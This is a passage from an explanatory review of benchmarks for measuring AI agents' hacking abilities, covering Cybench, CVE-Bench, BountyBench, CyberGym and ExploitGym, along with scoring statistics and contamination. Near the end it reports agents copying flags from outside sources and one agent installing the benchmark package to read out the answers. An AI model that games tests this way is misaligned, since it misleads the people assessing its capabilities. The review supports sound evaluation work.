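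Keeping only the best prompt causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose five prompts all have a true success rate of 50 percent and the testers run each one ten times. The best of the five will succeed about 68 percent of the time on average, by luck alone. Testers can correct for this by running the winning prompt again and reporting only the new runs.

The team acknowledges several limits. Its challenges cover the tactics but only about 2 percent of the techniques and sub-techniques beneath them. The team did not choose these techniques at random. It ranked techniques partly by how easily it could simulate them, and rated those that require simulated human behaviour as the hardest. The challenge based on a deceptive email avoids simulating that behaviour by telling the agent that its target opens every link, so it does not test persuasion. Performance also varied so much between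 set-ups that the team doubted it had found any model's best performance.

Elsewhere the paper goes further and concludes that its results show that language models are a security risk in the hands of malicious actors. Fifteen short puzzles without defenders are weak evidence for this, though it may well have been true. The team has since said that it cannot claim its results generalise to the real world.

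### From custom harnesses to shared software

The 3CB team had to write its own harness, as most teams did at the time. The team later called its harness nearly obsolete and said it would now build on Inspect, AISI's free toolkit for testing AI models, released in May 2024. Inspect connects to different companies' models, runs agents, scores their answers and keeps the logs. Inspect Cyber, which AISI added in 2025, extends the toolkit to hacking tests.

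In Inspect Cyber, a tester writes one file describing the evaluation, including the prompt and the flag, and another describing the machines and the network between them. According to AISI's *Evaluation Configuration*, a tester can also define variants of a task that differ only in, say, the prompt or an added protection on the server. This makes controlled comparisons easy to set up.

Two testers who use the same software may still measure different things. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* now has a version for Inspect, on which GPT-4o solves 9 of 11 tasks (81.8 percent). The original figure was 73 percent, but that was an average success rate, whereas the new figure counts every task that GPT-4o solved with at least one prompt. The new version also omits the original command formats and the four hardest challenges.

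The 11 tasks do not quite match the 11 public challenges in the paper, because they include a basic programming exercise and a web-browsing task, and omit the challenges on data theft and on keeping access to a machine. The scoring can also differ. A tester who changes the number of repeats without changing a second option gets the average over repeats, whereas the benchmark counts a challenge as completed if any attempt succeeds. The documentation warns about this and says that its completion rates are not directly comparable with the paper's, but a reader who sees only "3CB" beside a percentage would not know this.

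Inspect has nevertheless become a common foundation for this work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated effort among the reasons. AISI reported in June 2026 that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had built its platform on Inspect. CAISI and other government institutions also use Inspect. AISI uses Inspect Cyber for everything from single CTF challenges to ranges that simulate company networks and critical infrastructure.

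A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests, including a version of Cybench. This version includes stored solutions for some of the challenges, so testers can first check that those challenges work. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved. It asks anyone else who finds a fault in a test to send the logs that show it.

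Not every team uses a shared toolkit. Irregular, for example, has its own evaluation platform, which several leading AI companies use. An error in shared code could distort many organisations' results at once, though many more people are in a position to notice it.

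## Which tasks should stand for hacking ability?

Shared software makes a test easy to rerun, but a benchmark's designers still have to choose a set of tasks to stand for hacking ability, because nobody can test every way of breaking into a computer. Most designers have used questions about hacking, puzzles from competitions, or flaws previously found in real software.

### Knowledge questions

The easiest kind of test to run has the model answer questions about hacking rather than do any. WMDP (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark from 2024, has nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, alongside others on biology and chemistry. The model chooses from four answers to each question, and its score is the share it gets right. Some tests in Meta's CyberSecEval family require written answers, and a second language model grades how useful they would be for an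 attack.

A high score on security questions shows that a model knows facts about security, but the model may only have memorised them. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that it is hard to write questions that resist memorisation and still reflect how attacks work. The questions also do not test whether a model can issue commands and recover from errors, which many early open-weight models failed to do.

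A low score can be more informative than a high one, because a model that doesn't know what a common attack is will probably not carry one out. But this only holds if the model didn't refuse to answer.

### Competition puzzles

CTF challenges require the model to act. InterCode-CTF has 100, all from PicoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. NYU CTF Bench has 200 from CSAW, a university-level competition run by New York University students. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024.

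In Cybench, the agent gets a short description, some files and, for many puzzles, the address of a server to attack. It succeeds if it returns the flag. In one puzzle, the files are a copy of a website's code with a dummy flag in it, and the real flag is on the server. The agent has to notice that the code reveals a password and that the second login check contains a mistake, then use both on the live site.

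A high score on such a set shows that the agent can find and use a planted weakness in a small system when it knows there is one. The score also depends heavily on the mix of puzzles. Sixteen of Cybench's 40 are about cryptography, and only two are in the category for exploiting flaws in programs. An agent that solved all the cryptography puzzles and no others would score 40 percent, while one that solved only the two program exploitation puzzles would score 5 percent.

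The age of the puzzles matters too. The NYU team reported that Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 CSAW finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 puzzles may have been harder, but the model may also have seen solutions to the older ones. The Cybench team chose recent competitions for this reason, though this protection weakens as newer models train on newer data.

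Flags give no partial credit, so Cybench also splits each puzzle into intermediate questions, such as which file contains the weakness. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10 percent of the puzzles unaided, well behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 17.5 percent, but it scored 47 percent on the intermediate questions, the highest of the eight models tested.

### First-solve time as a measure of difficulty

A score of 17.5 percent means solving seven puzzles out of 40, which is hard to interpret without some idea of how difficult those seven were. NYU CTF Bench bases its difficulty ratings on the points that CSAW's organisers assign to each puzzle before the competition, so the ratings are predictions. Cybench instead uses first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve the puzzle during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

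In the 2024 tests, no model working unaided solved a puzzle with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. Of the puzzles at or below 11 minutes, at least one model solved 73 percent. The 11-minute limit is much easier to interpret than a percentage score, which depends on the mix of puzzles. If the team had added 20 more puzzles of the kind that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already solve, its score would have risen from 7 in 40 to 27 in 60, or 45 percent, but the 11-minute limit would not have changed. The models also had a lot of room to improve, since the hardest puzzle took humans 136 times as long as the hardest one any model had solved. Later models have gone far beyond the 11-minute limit.

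First-solve time is the time of the fastest team among hundreds or thousands (4,493 teams entered the largest of the four competitions), so a typical professional would need longer. A puzzle with a first-solve time of 11 minutes might take most people hours. In some competitions, the clock starts when the whole event does, so a puzzle can have a long first-solve time partly because the good teams tried other puzzles first.

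The solve times were not collected the same way for every competition. For two of them, the team copied the times of automatic announcements in a chat channel. For the largest, it had to look up when each team had solved each puzzle, and it checked only the eight teams that had solved everything. Another team may have been faster, so those times are upper limits on the fastest time. Cybench cautions against comparing times across competitions. This affects the puzzle rated at 52 minutes that GPT-4o solved with hints, which came from a different competition than most of the others.

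First-solve times also measure how hard puzzles are for people. More than a quarter of the puzzles that a human team solved within 11 minutes were too hard for every model, much as 3CB's supposedly easy password search was. First-solve time describes the rough limit of a model's ability well, but it is less reliable for predicting whether the model will solve a particular puzzle.

### Known flaws in real software

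Competition organisers design their puzzles to be solvable, so several teams have tried to get closer to real attacks by building benchmarks from flaws in software that people use. The April 2024 study of 15 known vulnerabilities also used such flaws, but the later benchmarks come with targets that others can rebuild and written rules for success. These benchmarks differ from one another mainly in where the agent starts and how far it has to get.

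*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 flaws in free web applications, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. The team included members of the group behind the April 2024 study. The agent gets the application's address and a list of eight goals, such as reading protected files, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. In the one-day version it also gets the public description of the flaw. In what the team calls the zero-day version it doesn't, although the flaws are public.

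The agent succeeds if it achieves any of the eight goals, by any route. In one case an agent ignored the flaw it had been told about and got in through a weaker login form. AutoGPT, one of the three agent designs in the study, did better without descriptions of the flaws than with them, because it looked for easier flaws. A high score therefore shows that an agent can break into badly flawed web applications, but not that it can exploit a given vulnerability.

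The paper's scores conflict. The introduction gives 13 percent as the best one-day result, but the results section gives 25 percent for the one-day version and 13 percent for the zero-day version. These scores are now out of date. A table of published results in *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 90 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on version 1.0 of the benchmark.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw becomes three tasks. In the first, the agent has to find a flaw without being told what it is. In the second, it is given the details and has to exploit the flaw. In the third, it has to repair the flaw without breaking the rest of the software.

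BountyBench ties a successful attack to a particular flaw by running the agent's attack on both the vulnerable software and a repaired copy. If the attack works only on the vulnerable version, it must have depended on the flaw that the repair removed. The best scores in 2025 were 12.5 percent for finding flaws, 67.5 percent for exploiting them and 90 percent for repairing them, so anyone who quotes a BountyBench score needs to say which task it was for.

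The reward for each task is a useful indication of how much a company cared about the flaw, but it doesn't measure the damage an attacker could have done. An agent's total also depends on which flaws it solves, not only on how many. Two versions of OpenAI's coding agent each repaired 90 percent of the flaws, but their totals were $14,152 and $14,422.

Building such tasks by hand is slow. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by drawing on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on random inputs and records the ones that make them crash. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The agent gets the source code, typically hundreds of thousands of lines, and a description of the flaw with a median length of 24 words. It has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one.

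Testers can also vary how much help the agent gets. An agent running on GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5 percent of the flaws without a description of them, compared with a little under 10 percent in the standard setting, which includes one. It did better still when it also got a record of the crash, and the setting with the most help added the repair. The four settings let testers separate skill at finding a flaw from skill at triggering one that has already been described.

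CyberGym's size makes its scores statistically steadier, but where its tasks come from limits what those scores measure. Nearly all the flaws are memory-handling errors in C and C++ programs, because those are the errors that the crash detectors catch. A model also only has to cause a crash, so it could score 100 percent without ever taking control of a computer.

*ExploitGym* starts roughly where CyberGym stops. The agent gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, and has two hours to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorised code. Of the 898 instances, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent proves that the attack worked by reading a flag that only a successful attacker can read, and a second AI agent reads the log to check that the attack used the intended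 flaw.

This second check lowered the scores substantially. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the flaw it had been given. For GPT-5.5 the numbers were 210 and 120. The two models look almost equal on total flags captured, but Mythos Preview is well ahead once the second check is applied. The check suits a company that wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the larger numbers are arguably better for estimating risk.

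Those runs had standard protections switched off. When the testers turned them on and repeated the successful cases, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Many ExploitGym tasks have no known solution, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown, and 157 out of 898 may understate the share of solvable tasks that Mythos Preview completed.

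| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles | Returning the flag | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web flaws | Any of eight kinds of damage | 13% or 25% (GPT-4o, March 2025); 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) |
| BountyBench | 40 flaws, three tasks each | An attack that fails once the flaw is repaired, or a working repair | Find 12.5%, exploit 67.5%, repair 90% (best agents, May 2025) |
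| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | A crash that the repair prevents | 22% (GPT-5, 2025, on 300 of the tasks) |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | Running forbidden code through the given flaw | 17.5% (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) |

Newer models have long overtaken those tested in 2024 and 2025, but the older scores still show how little a percentage means on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5 percent in 2024 on puzzles that the quickest humans solved in minutes. Claude Mythos Preview got the same score in 2026 on ExploitGym, which involved building working attacks against browsers and operating systems. ExploitGym has no equivalent of first-solve time, so its score can't be translated into human terms in the same way.

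Designers have started to combine the stages. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which covers 920 flaws in 139 projects, the agent has to find a flaw, trigger it and then repair it. But all of these benchmarks test only work on software flaws, which are only one part of an attack.

### Starting from recorded attacks

Google DeepMind tried to choose tasks by working backwards from what attackers do. Rodriguez and colleagues called existing evaluations "ad-hoc", meaning that testers picked tasks without thinking systematically about the phases of an attack. By this definition, even a well-documented public benchmark that anyone can rerun can be ad hoc. They added that knowing a model scored highly on, say, a reverse-engineering puzzle doesn't help a defender decide what to do about it.

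Their method starts with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. From these and from reports of major incidents, they built seven typical attack chains (the main text names only six, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws). They compare this collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Like that basket, the collection needs updating as attackers change their habits.

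They then divided each chain into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, and looked for bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a stage that takes a lot of time, labour or expertise, or that attackers can't easily repeat against many targets. They reasoned that AI changes the threat most where it eases a bottleneck. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 70 to find a usable flaw and two to write a deceptive email. An AI that writes the email instantly saves 2 percent of the time, while one that halves the search for a flaw saves 35 percent.

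Finally, the team and outside partners wrote 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. In some, the agent has to exploit a flaw in a single program. In others, it has to work through a small network or complete a task without setting off monitoring software. The agent could run up to 30 commands per attempt, and it succeeded if the flag appeared in its commands, their output or its answer.

The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16 percent. It solved both of the trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. However, the paper's list of solved challenges includes one labelled hard, so either the list or this breakdown must be wrong. The team concluded in March 2025 that the model, which is now several generations old, could neither carry out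 a whole attack nor give much help with a serious one.

The authors put most stress on the difference between stages. The model solved 40 percent of the challenges on avoiding detection and similar skills, 30 percent of those on developing malware, 11 percent on reconnaissance and 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities. They argue that other testers have paid too much attention to exploitation and too little to evasion.

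They are probably right that evasion deserves more tests, since almost none of the benchmarks above include it. But the percentages only weakly support the claim that AI helps more with evasion than with exploitation. Only 12 challenges were solved in total, so each percentage is based on a handful of successes. The groups of challenges also differed in difficulty. The authors suggest that the model did well on evasion partly because those tasks didn't require long sequences of faultless commands.

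The framework is about costs and proposes measures such as how quickly a person finishes a stage with and without AI, but the results are mostly solve rates. A model that solves 40 percent of a set of challenges might save an attacker weeks or no time, depending on how quickly the attacker could have done the same work with ordinary tools.

### Many techniques or a few costly stages

3CB was designed to include at least one challenge for every tactic in ATT&CK, while the DeepMind benchmark concentrates on the stages where attackers struggle.

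With a broad set of tasks, designers don't have to guess which ones will matter. The DeepMind team's records show how people were trying to use AI at the time, which depended on what AI was then good at. If attackers didn't ask for help with some stage because the models were useless at it, that stage would look unimportant in the records, and a benchmark based on them could miss models becoming good at it. (The team did try to correct for this by also considering what future models might do.) The attacker's bottleneck also moves to another stage once AI makes one stage easy.

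Covering many tactics with a small number of tasks means testing each tactic very thinly. One puzzle can't show much about a tactic that contains dozens of techniques, and an average over all the puzzles gives a stage that takes attackers little effort the same weight as one that takes a lot. A model could improve its average considerably by getting better at things that attackers already find easy.

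For judging whether a model makes attacks more likely, a limited budget seems better spent on in-depth tests of the attack stages that require the most resources, provided someone keeps checking which stages those are. A broad set of simple tasks is still worth running alongside these tests to notice surprises, but its average score can't support a claim about risk.

### Realism and the cost of testing

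More realistic tasks usually cost more to build and run. That cost has become a legal issue in the European Union. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and EU law says such requirements must be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what proportionality means for testing. Several of them work at the European AI Office, part of the EU body that enforces these rules.

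They weigh what an evaluation reveals about a risk against the burden it imposes. An evaluation is more informative if it resembles real conditions, can detect changes in performance, relates to the risk in question and follows sound measurement practice. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and disruption to the company's business. A regulator should not demand an evaluation if a less burdensome one would be equally informative, or if the burden clearly outweighs what anyone would learn.

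They therefore propose a tiered approach, in which testers start with a cheap test and move to harder, more realistic ones only if the model does well. A model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed in the real world, though success on them is only weak evidence of danger. Their example of a cheap first test is HonestCyberEval, which plants artificial flaws in code and shows the model the relevant passages. BountyBench and CyberGym would come later.

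Tiered testing is sensible, but a model's failure is informative only if it fails across a broad range of tasks and the testers tried hard to elicit its abilities. The cheap tiers may also screen out few of the leading models. If models already score 90 percent on a test, every new one will move on to the next tier.

The paper's ranking of the three benchmarks is less convincing. Mougan and colleagues describe CyberGym as a highly realistic test of discovering and exploiting flaws from start to finish. But its main task gives the agent a description of the flaw and asks it only to cause a crash, and Wang and colleagues say they have yet to add exploitation. CyberGym is the largest of the three, but BountyBench covers a wider variety of flaws and comes closer to a real attack with far fewer tasks.

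The paper also doesn't quantify the burden, but the benchmarks' own papers allow a rough comparison. Running CVE-Bench in 2025 cost less than $100, and running all of CyberGym cost about $3,000. In the ExploitGym tests, GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computation per task, or roughly $31,000 for a single attempt at all 898 tasks. Ten attempts at each would cost over $300,000. These figures come from different models with different limits, but the range is wide enough that a university group and a large AI company would reasonably choose different tests.

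Testers can sometimes save money by running fewer tasks without losing much precision. CyberGym has an official subset of 300 tasks, about a fifth of the total. For a model that solves half of them, the usual margin of error is about six percentage points, compared with two and a half for the full set. The subset can therefore distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but not two models with similar scores. With only 40 tasks, the margin is about 15 points.

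Expert time is harder to reduce. Each CVE-Bench task took 5 to 24 hours of skilled work to build, or 200 to 960 hours for a set of 40. CyberGym could be much larger because OSS-Fuzz had already found the flaws and stored the inputs that trigger them, and ExploitGym took many of its tasks from the same collection. The largest benchmarks therefore test the kinds of flaw that automated tools are good at finding. Nobody has a comparable collection of tasks for evading a security team or moving undetected through a company's network, so those skills get far fewer tests, however important they are to attackers.

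## When can two models' scores be trusted and compared?

In the summer of 2026, two teams ran several of the same models on Cybench and got very different scores. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, the median model recovered the flag in only 36 percent of its runs. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested five of the same six models with less money per attempt, and four of the five solved between 72 and 94 percent of the puzzles. (The fifth, which had a much lower spending limit, solved 44 percent.)

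The puzzles were almost identical, so most of the gap between the two studies' scores must come from how the teams ran the models. The teams used different scaffolds, and in the first study at least one agent could not connect to the machine it was meant to attack. Comparing one model's score from the first study with another model's score from the second would therefore reflect differences in the set-ups more than differences in the models.

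### Command formats and scaffolds

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* measured how one small part of the set-up, the format in which a model marks its commands, affected completion rates. It compared three formats, allowing for some challenges being harder than others. XML puts a label before and after the command, Markdown puts the command in a marked block, and JSON puts it in quotation marks inside a structured record.

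GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON. The format also made a marked difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model, but much less for Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2. The team found no simple reason for this. One possibility is that terminal commands are full of quotation marks and backslashes, which need extra characters in JSON, so a model can choose the right command but make a mistake when writing it in that format.

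In 3CB's main results, GPT-4o was only four points ahead of Llama, so the choice of format can easily change a score by more than the gap between two models. Testers who made every model use JSON would treat the models alike, but would also penalise GPT-4o for a weakness that an attacker could remove by editing the prompt.

Scaffolds can have a similar effect. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) ran three models in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench. GPT-4.1 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both, with 19.4 percent to Gemini's 17.2 in EnIGMA and 14.4 percent to 12.8 in D-CIPHER. But Gemini scored higher in EnIGMA than GPT-4.1 did in D-CIPHER, so if two papers had each tested one of the models in a different scaffold, readers could have got the ranking backwards.

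### Spending limits

To see how much the budget affects scores, Kassianik and colleagues gave agents three attempts at each of 39 Cybench puzzles, with a limit of $2.10 in model fees per attempt. They then rescored the same attempts, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures. Each model's two scores come from the same runs, so only the limit differs.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
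|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

The three models rank in the same order under both spending limits, but DeepSeek's lead over Claude shrinks from about 20 points to 12, and nobody knows how the models would compare at $5. The scores under the 80-cent limit probably understate what the models could do for that amount, because the agents did not know their budget and might have taken a more direct route if they had known it was small.

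Scores also depend on whether the limit is set in dollars or tokens. DeepSeek v4 Flash is cheap, so under a dollar limit it could issue an average of 145 commands and other tool calls per attempt, compared with 24 for Claude Opus 4.8. A dollar limit is useful for measuring what an attacker can buy, but it is less suitable for comparing the models themselves, since a price cut alone could raise a model's score. A token limit avoids this problem, though different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

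AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens per attempt raises success in its cyber tests by roughly the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added five points, a model would score ten points higher with 10 million tokens than with 2.5 million, and a reader who saw only the two scores might mistake the difference for progress.

AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely. But in July 2026, after tests that included software engineering and mathematics, it reported that fixed budgets can also understate what models can do in other fields. The best remedy is to publish a curve of success against spending, as Kassianik and colleagues did, so that readers can compare two models at any budget both teams tested.

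### Safeguards and refusals

Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored zero in the same Cybench tests because its safeguards blocked all 117 attempts before it had run any commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4 percent, or 11 successes. It must therefore have solved the puzzle every time it didn't refuse, though it may have refused the harder puzzles more often. Sol also had the lowest cost per solved puzzle in the main results, 42 cents, largely because refusing costs almost nothing.

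After OpenAI verified their account, the testers ran Sol again and it scored 87.2 percent. Kassianik and colleagues do not credit verification with the whole rise, because the two runs were on different dates and OpenAI's systems may also have changed. Their caution seems justified, since GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, did worse on Cybench after verification, and all three GPT-5.6 models did worse on a separate test of defensive work.

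Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense when a test measures what a member of the public can get a model to do, but not when it measures what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. AISI can switch off the developers' filters as a trusted testing partner, and it acknowledges that this does not reflect how the public uses the models. An AISI score and an outsider's score for the same model therefore can't be compared directly. Excluding refused attempts would not solve the problem, because each model would then be scored on a different set of tasks.

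### Several attempts at one task

Testers also have to choose how many attempts a model gets. The earlier formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, requires the model's true success rate p, which nobody knows. Testers have only a record of n attempts, of which c succeeded. The usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To see where this comes from, imagine picking k of the recorded attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible selections, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of picking at least one success.

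Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts. For k = 1, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 8/10, or 20 percent. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent. Two reports could therefore correctly score the same runs at 20 percent and 78 percent.

Using 2/10 as the true success rate in the earlier formula gives 67 percent for k = 5. That method underestimates pass@5 on average, whereas the counting formula is right on average. With only ten attempts, though, even the counting formula's estimate is imprecise. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 6 and 51 percent, so the true pass@5 could be anywhere between about 25 and 97 percent.

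The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per task, can even reverse a ranking. For example, model A might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while model B has a 20 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. At k = 1, A scores 50 percent and B scores 20 percent. At k = 10, A still scores 50 percent, but B scores 89 percent. A is the better choice for an attacker who will be noticed after one failure, and B for an attacker who can keep trying. Both rankings are valid, but a pass@1 score for one model can't be compared with a pass@10 score for another.

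### How much 15 tasks can show

More attempts give a better estimate of how a model does on the tasks in the test, but not of how it would do on other tasks. How well the test predicts performance on other tasks depends on how many tasks it has and how the testers chose them.

Take a model that solves 13 of 15 tasks, as GPT-4 did in the April 2024 study of known vulnerabilities. The simplest way to calculate a 95 percent interval puts the true rate between 69 and 104 percent, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate p for which the observed rate would be no more than 1.96 standard errors away, using the standard error that p itself implies. For an observed rate r on n tasks, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

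(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1−r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A model that scores 13 out of 15 could plausibly have a true success rate from about 62 to 96 percent on such tasks.

Even this wide interval assumes that the 15 tasks are independent random draws from the larger set of tasks the reader cares about. Testers almost never choose tasks this way. The April 2024 study kept only flaws that the researchers could reproduce, and most were in web software. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were drawn, but not for a selection that favours easy tasks. It would be fair to apply it to well-documented flaws in similar open-source software, but misleading to apply it to software flaws in general.

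Running each of 15 challenges ten times gives 150 runs but still only 15 tasks, so a confidence interval calculated with n = 150 will be much too narrow. Kassianik and colleagues avoided this by grouping the three attempts at each puzzle and calculating their intervals from the variation between puzzles. CAISI recommends statistical models that also estimate each question's difficulty. It tried these on 22 leading AI models and three popular benchmarks, and found that they measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

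When two models attempt the same tasks, the most useful comparison is task by task. Suppose model A solves 13 of 15 tasks and model B solves 11. The tasks that both solved or both failed don't help to separate them. If A solved everything B did and two more, the evidence that A is better is about as strong as the evidence that a coin is biased after two heads in a row. To meet the usual standard for statistical significance, A would have to solve at least six tasks that B failed, and fail none that B solved. Readers can make this comparison only if testers publish results for each task instead of just a total.

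No number of attempts will separate two models that both score zero. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, found in early trials that no agent took full control of any of their ten practice machines. They therefore gave credit for intermediate steps, such as finding a password, and the best of ten models completed 35 percent of these. The partial scores let them rank the models. But they had also left out every model above a certain price, which probably excluded the strongest, so their conclusion that current agents "remain limited" applies only to cheaper ones. (The opposite problem, saturation, arises when every model scores close to 100 percent.)

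### Contamination

A high score can also mislead when the model had access to the answers. It may have trained on them, or the agent may find them during the test. CAISI points out that an agent can find answers this way even when the task is newer than the model.

Contamination probably helps newer models more than older ones, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Newer models have usually been trained on more recent data, so they are more likely to have seen the published solutions to an old benchmark. Some of the apparent progress between an old model and a new one may therefore come from memorised solutions.

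Lee and colleagues tried to measure the problem by entering agents in five live competitions in 2025, whose puzzles were new to everyone. All the agents played through a single team account to avoid distorting the competition. Software between the agents and the competition passed on only the first correct flag for each puzzle and hid each agent's successes from the others. Each agent had three attempts per puzzle, at about $3 each. On average, the agents solved 6.3 percent of the live puzzles and 14.4 percent of the older ones in NYU CTF Bench.

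The older puzzles date from 2017 to 2023, and all three models' training data runs past 2023, so contamination may explain the gap between scores on the two sets. A difference in difficulty may also explain it. A public rating of competitions suggested that the two sets were about equally hard, but Lee and colleagues call it a coarse measure and don't claim to have separated the two causes. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the old benchmark may have exaggerated their abilities while still allowing a fair comparison between them, perhaps because all three had had the chance to see the solutions.

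The team also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, which raised its score on the old puzzles from 12.6 to 24.1 percent. In the logs, agents copied a flag from an outside source 63 times and used a published solution eight times. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags, and read out the answer. The percentages imply 62 extra solves with the search tool, almost the same as the number of copied flags. Some of the 63 attempts may have failed, but most of the improvement probably came from copying.

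A third experiment is less convincing. Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER to rely only on its own reasoning and not to use anything it remembered about the puzzle, and its solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They treat this as a sign of contamination. But the instruction forbade "any pre-trained knowledge", which could also discourage a model from using ordinary security knowledge, and a model probably can't distinguish that knowledge from what it remembers about the puzzle.

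Testers have three main defences, each with a drawback. The first is to use new tasks, as live competitions do, but a competition can't be rerun. Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable intervals, and next year's models will face different puzzles. The researchers recommend relying mainly on live tests and treating fixed benchmarks as secondary. But comparing models released a year apart still requires a fixed benchmark, and live competitions are more useful as a check on whether its scores are inflated.

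Testers can also keep some tasks secret, as the 3CB team did with four of its 15. A model that does well on the public tasks and badly on the secret ones may have trained on the public ones. But the team held back the four hardest tasks, so every model should do worse on them, and a gap would be suspicious only if it widened from one model to the next. The tasks also become less secret with use, because testers have to send them to the model, usually on its maker's servers.

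Finally, testers can use flaws published after the model's training data ends. To compare two models, they need flaws newer than both models' training data, so they have to keep updating the set. Eleven of the 15 flaws in the April 2024 study were new to GPT-4, but none would be new to a model trained today. This method also fails if the agent can search the web, as it could in that study.

Testers can also check for contamination by taking away everything the model needs to work out the answer. Kassianik and colleagues did this with BOTS v1, a public test from 2017 in which models investigate recorded attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent with the recordings and tools, and 55 percent from the questions alone. Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent and 15 percent. Some answers may be guessable, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 had memorised them. But it makes the models' similar scores on the full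 test much weaker evidence that they are about equally good at investigating.

### How agents obtained their flags

In August 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examined what agents did before each flag appeared. The team ran six models in the D-CIPHER scaffold on 240 challenges from four collections, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Of the 1,435 attempts, 47 were unusable and 1,056 recovered a flag.

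The team converted each log into an ordered list of actions and results. Two language models from different companies acted as judges and identified the first action that actually attacked the target. Software located the first appearance of the flag. If the flag came from the target after an attack, the team counted the solve as genuine. Human reviewers examined the 127 flags that first appeared in the model's reasoning. Security researchers also judged 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7 percent of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without an attack.

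Agents obtained 72.9 percent of the flags by carrying out an attack. They worked out another 10.9 percent through reasoning, without running anything that revealed the flag. The remaining 16.2 percent were supported by neither an attack nor reasoning. In 151 of these cases, the flag was exposed where the agent could read it, and in 17 the model remembered it or looked it up.

Going by these numbers, badly hidden flags seem to be a bigger problem than contamination, but the method probably undercounts contamination because it detects only memorised flags. It can't distinguish a model that carries out a memorised solution from one that works the solution out.

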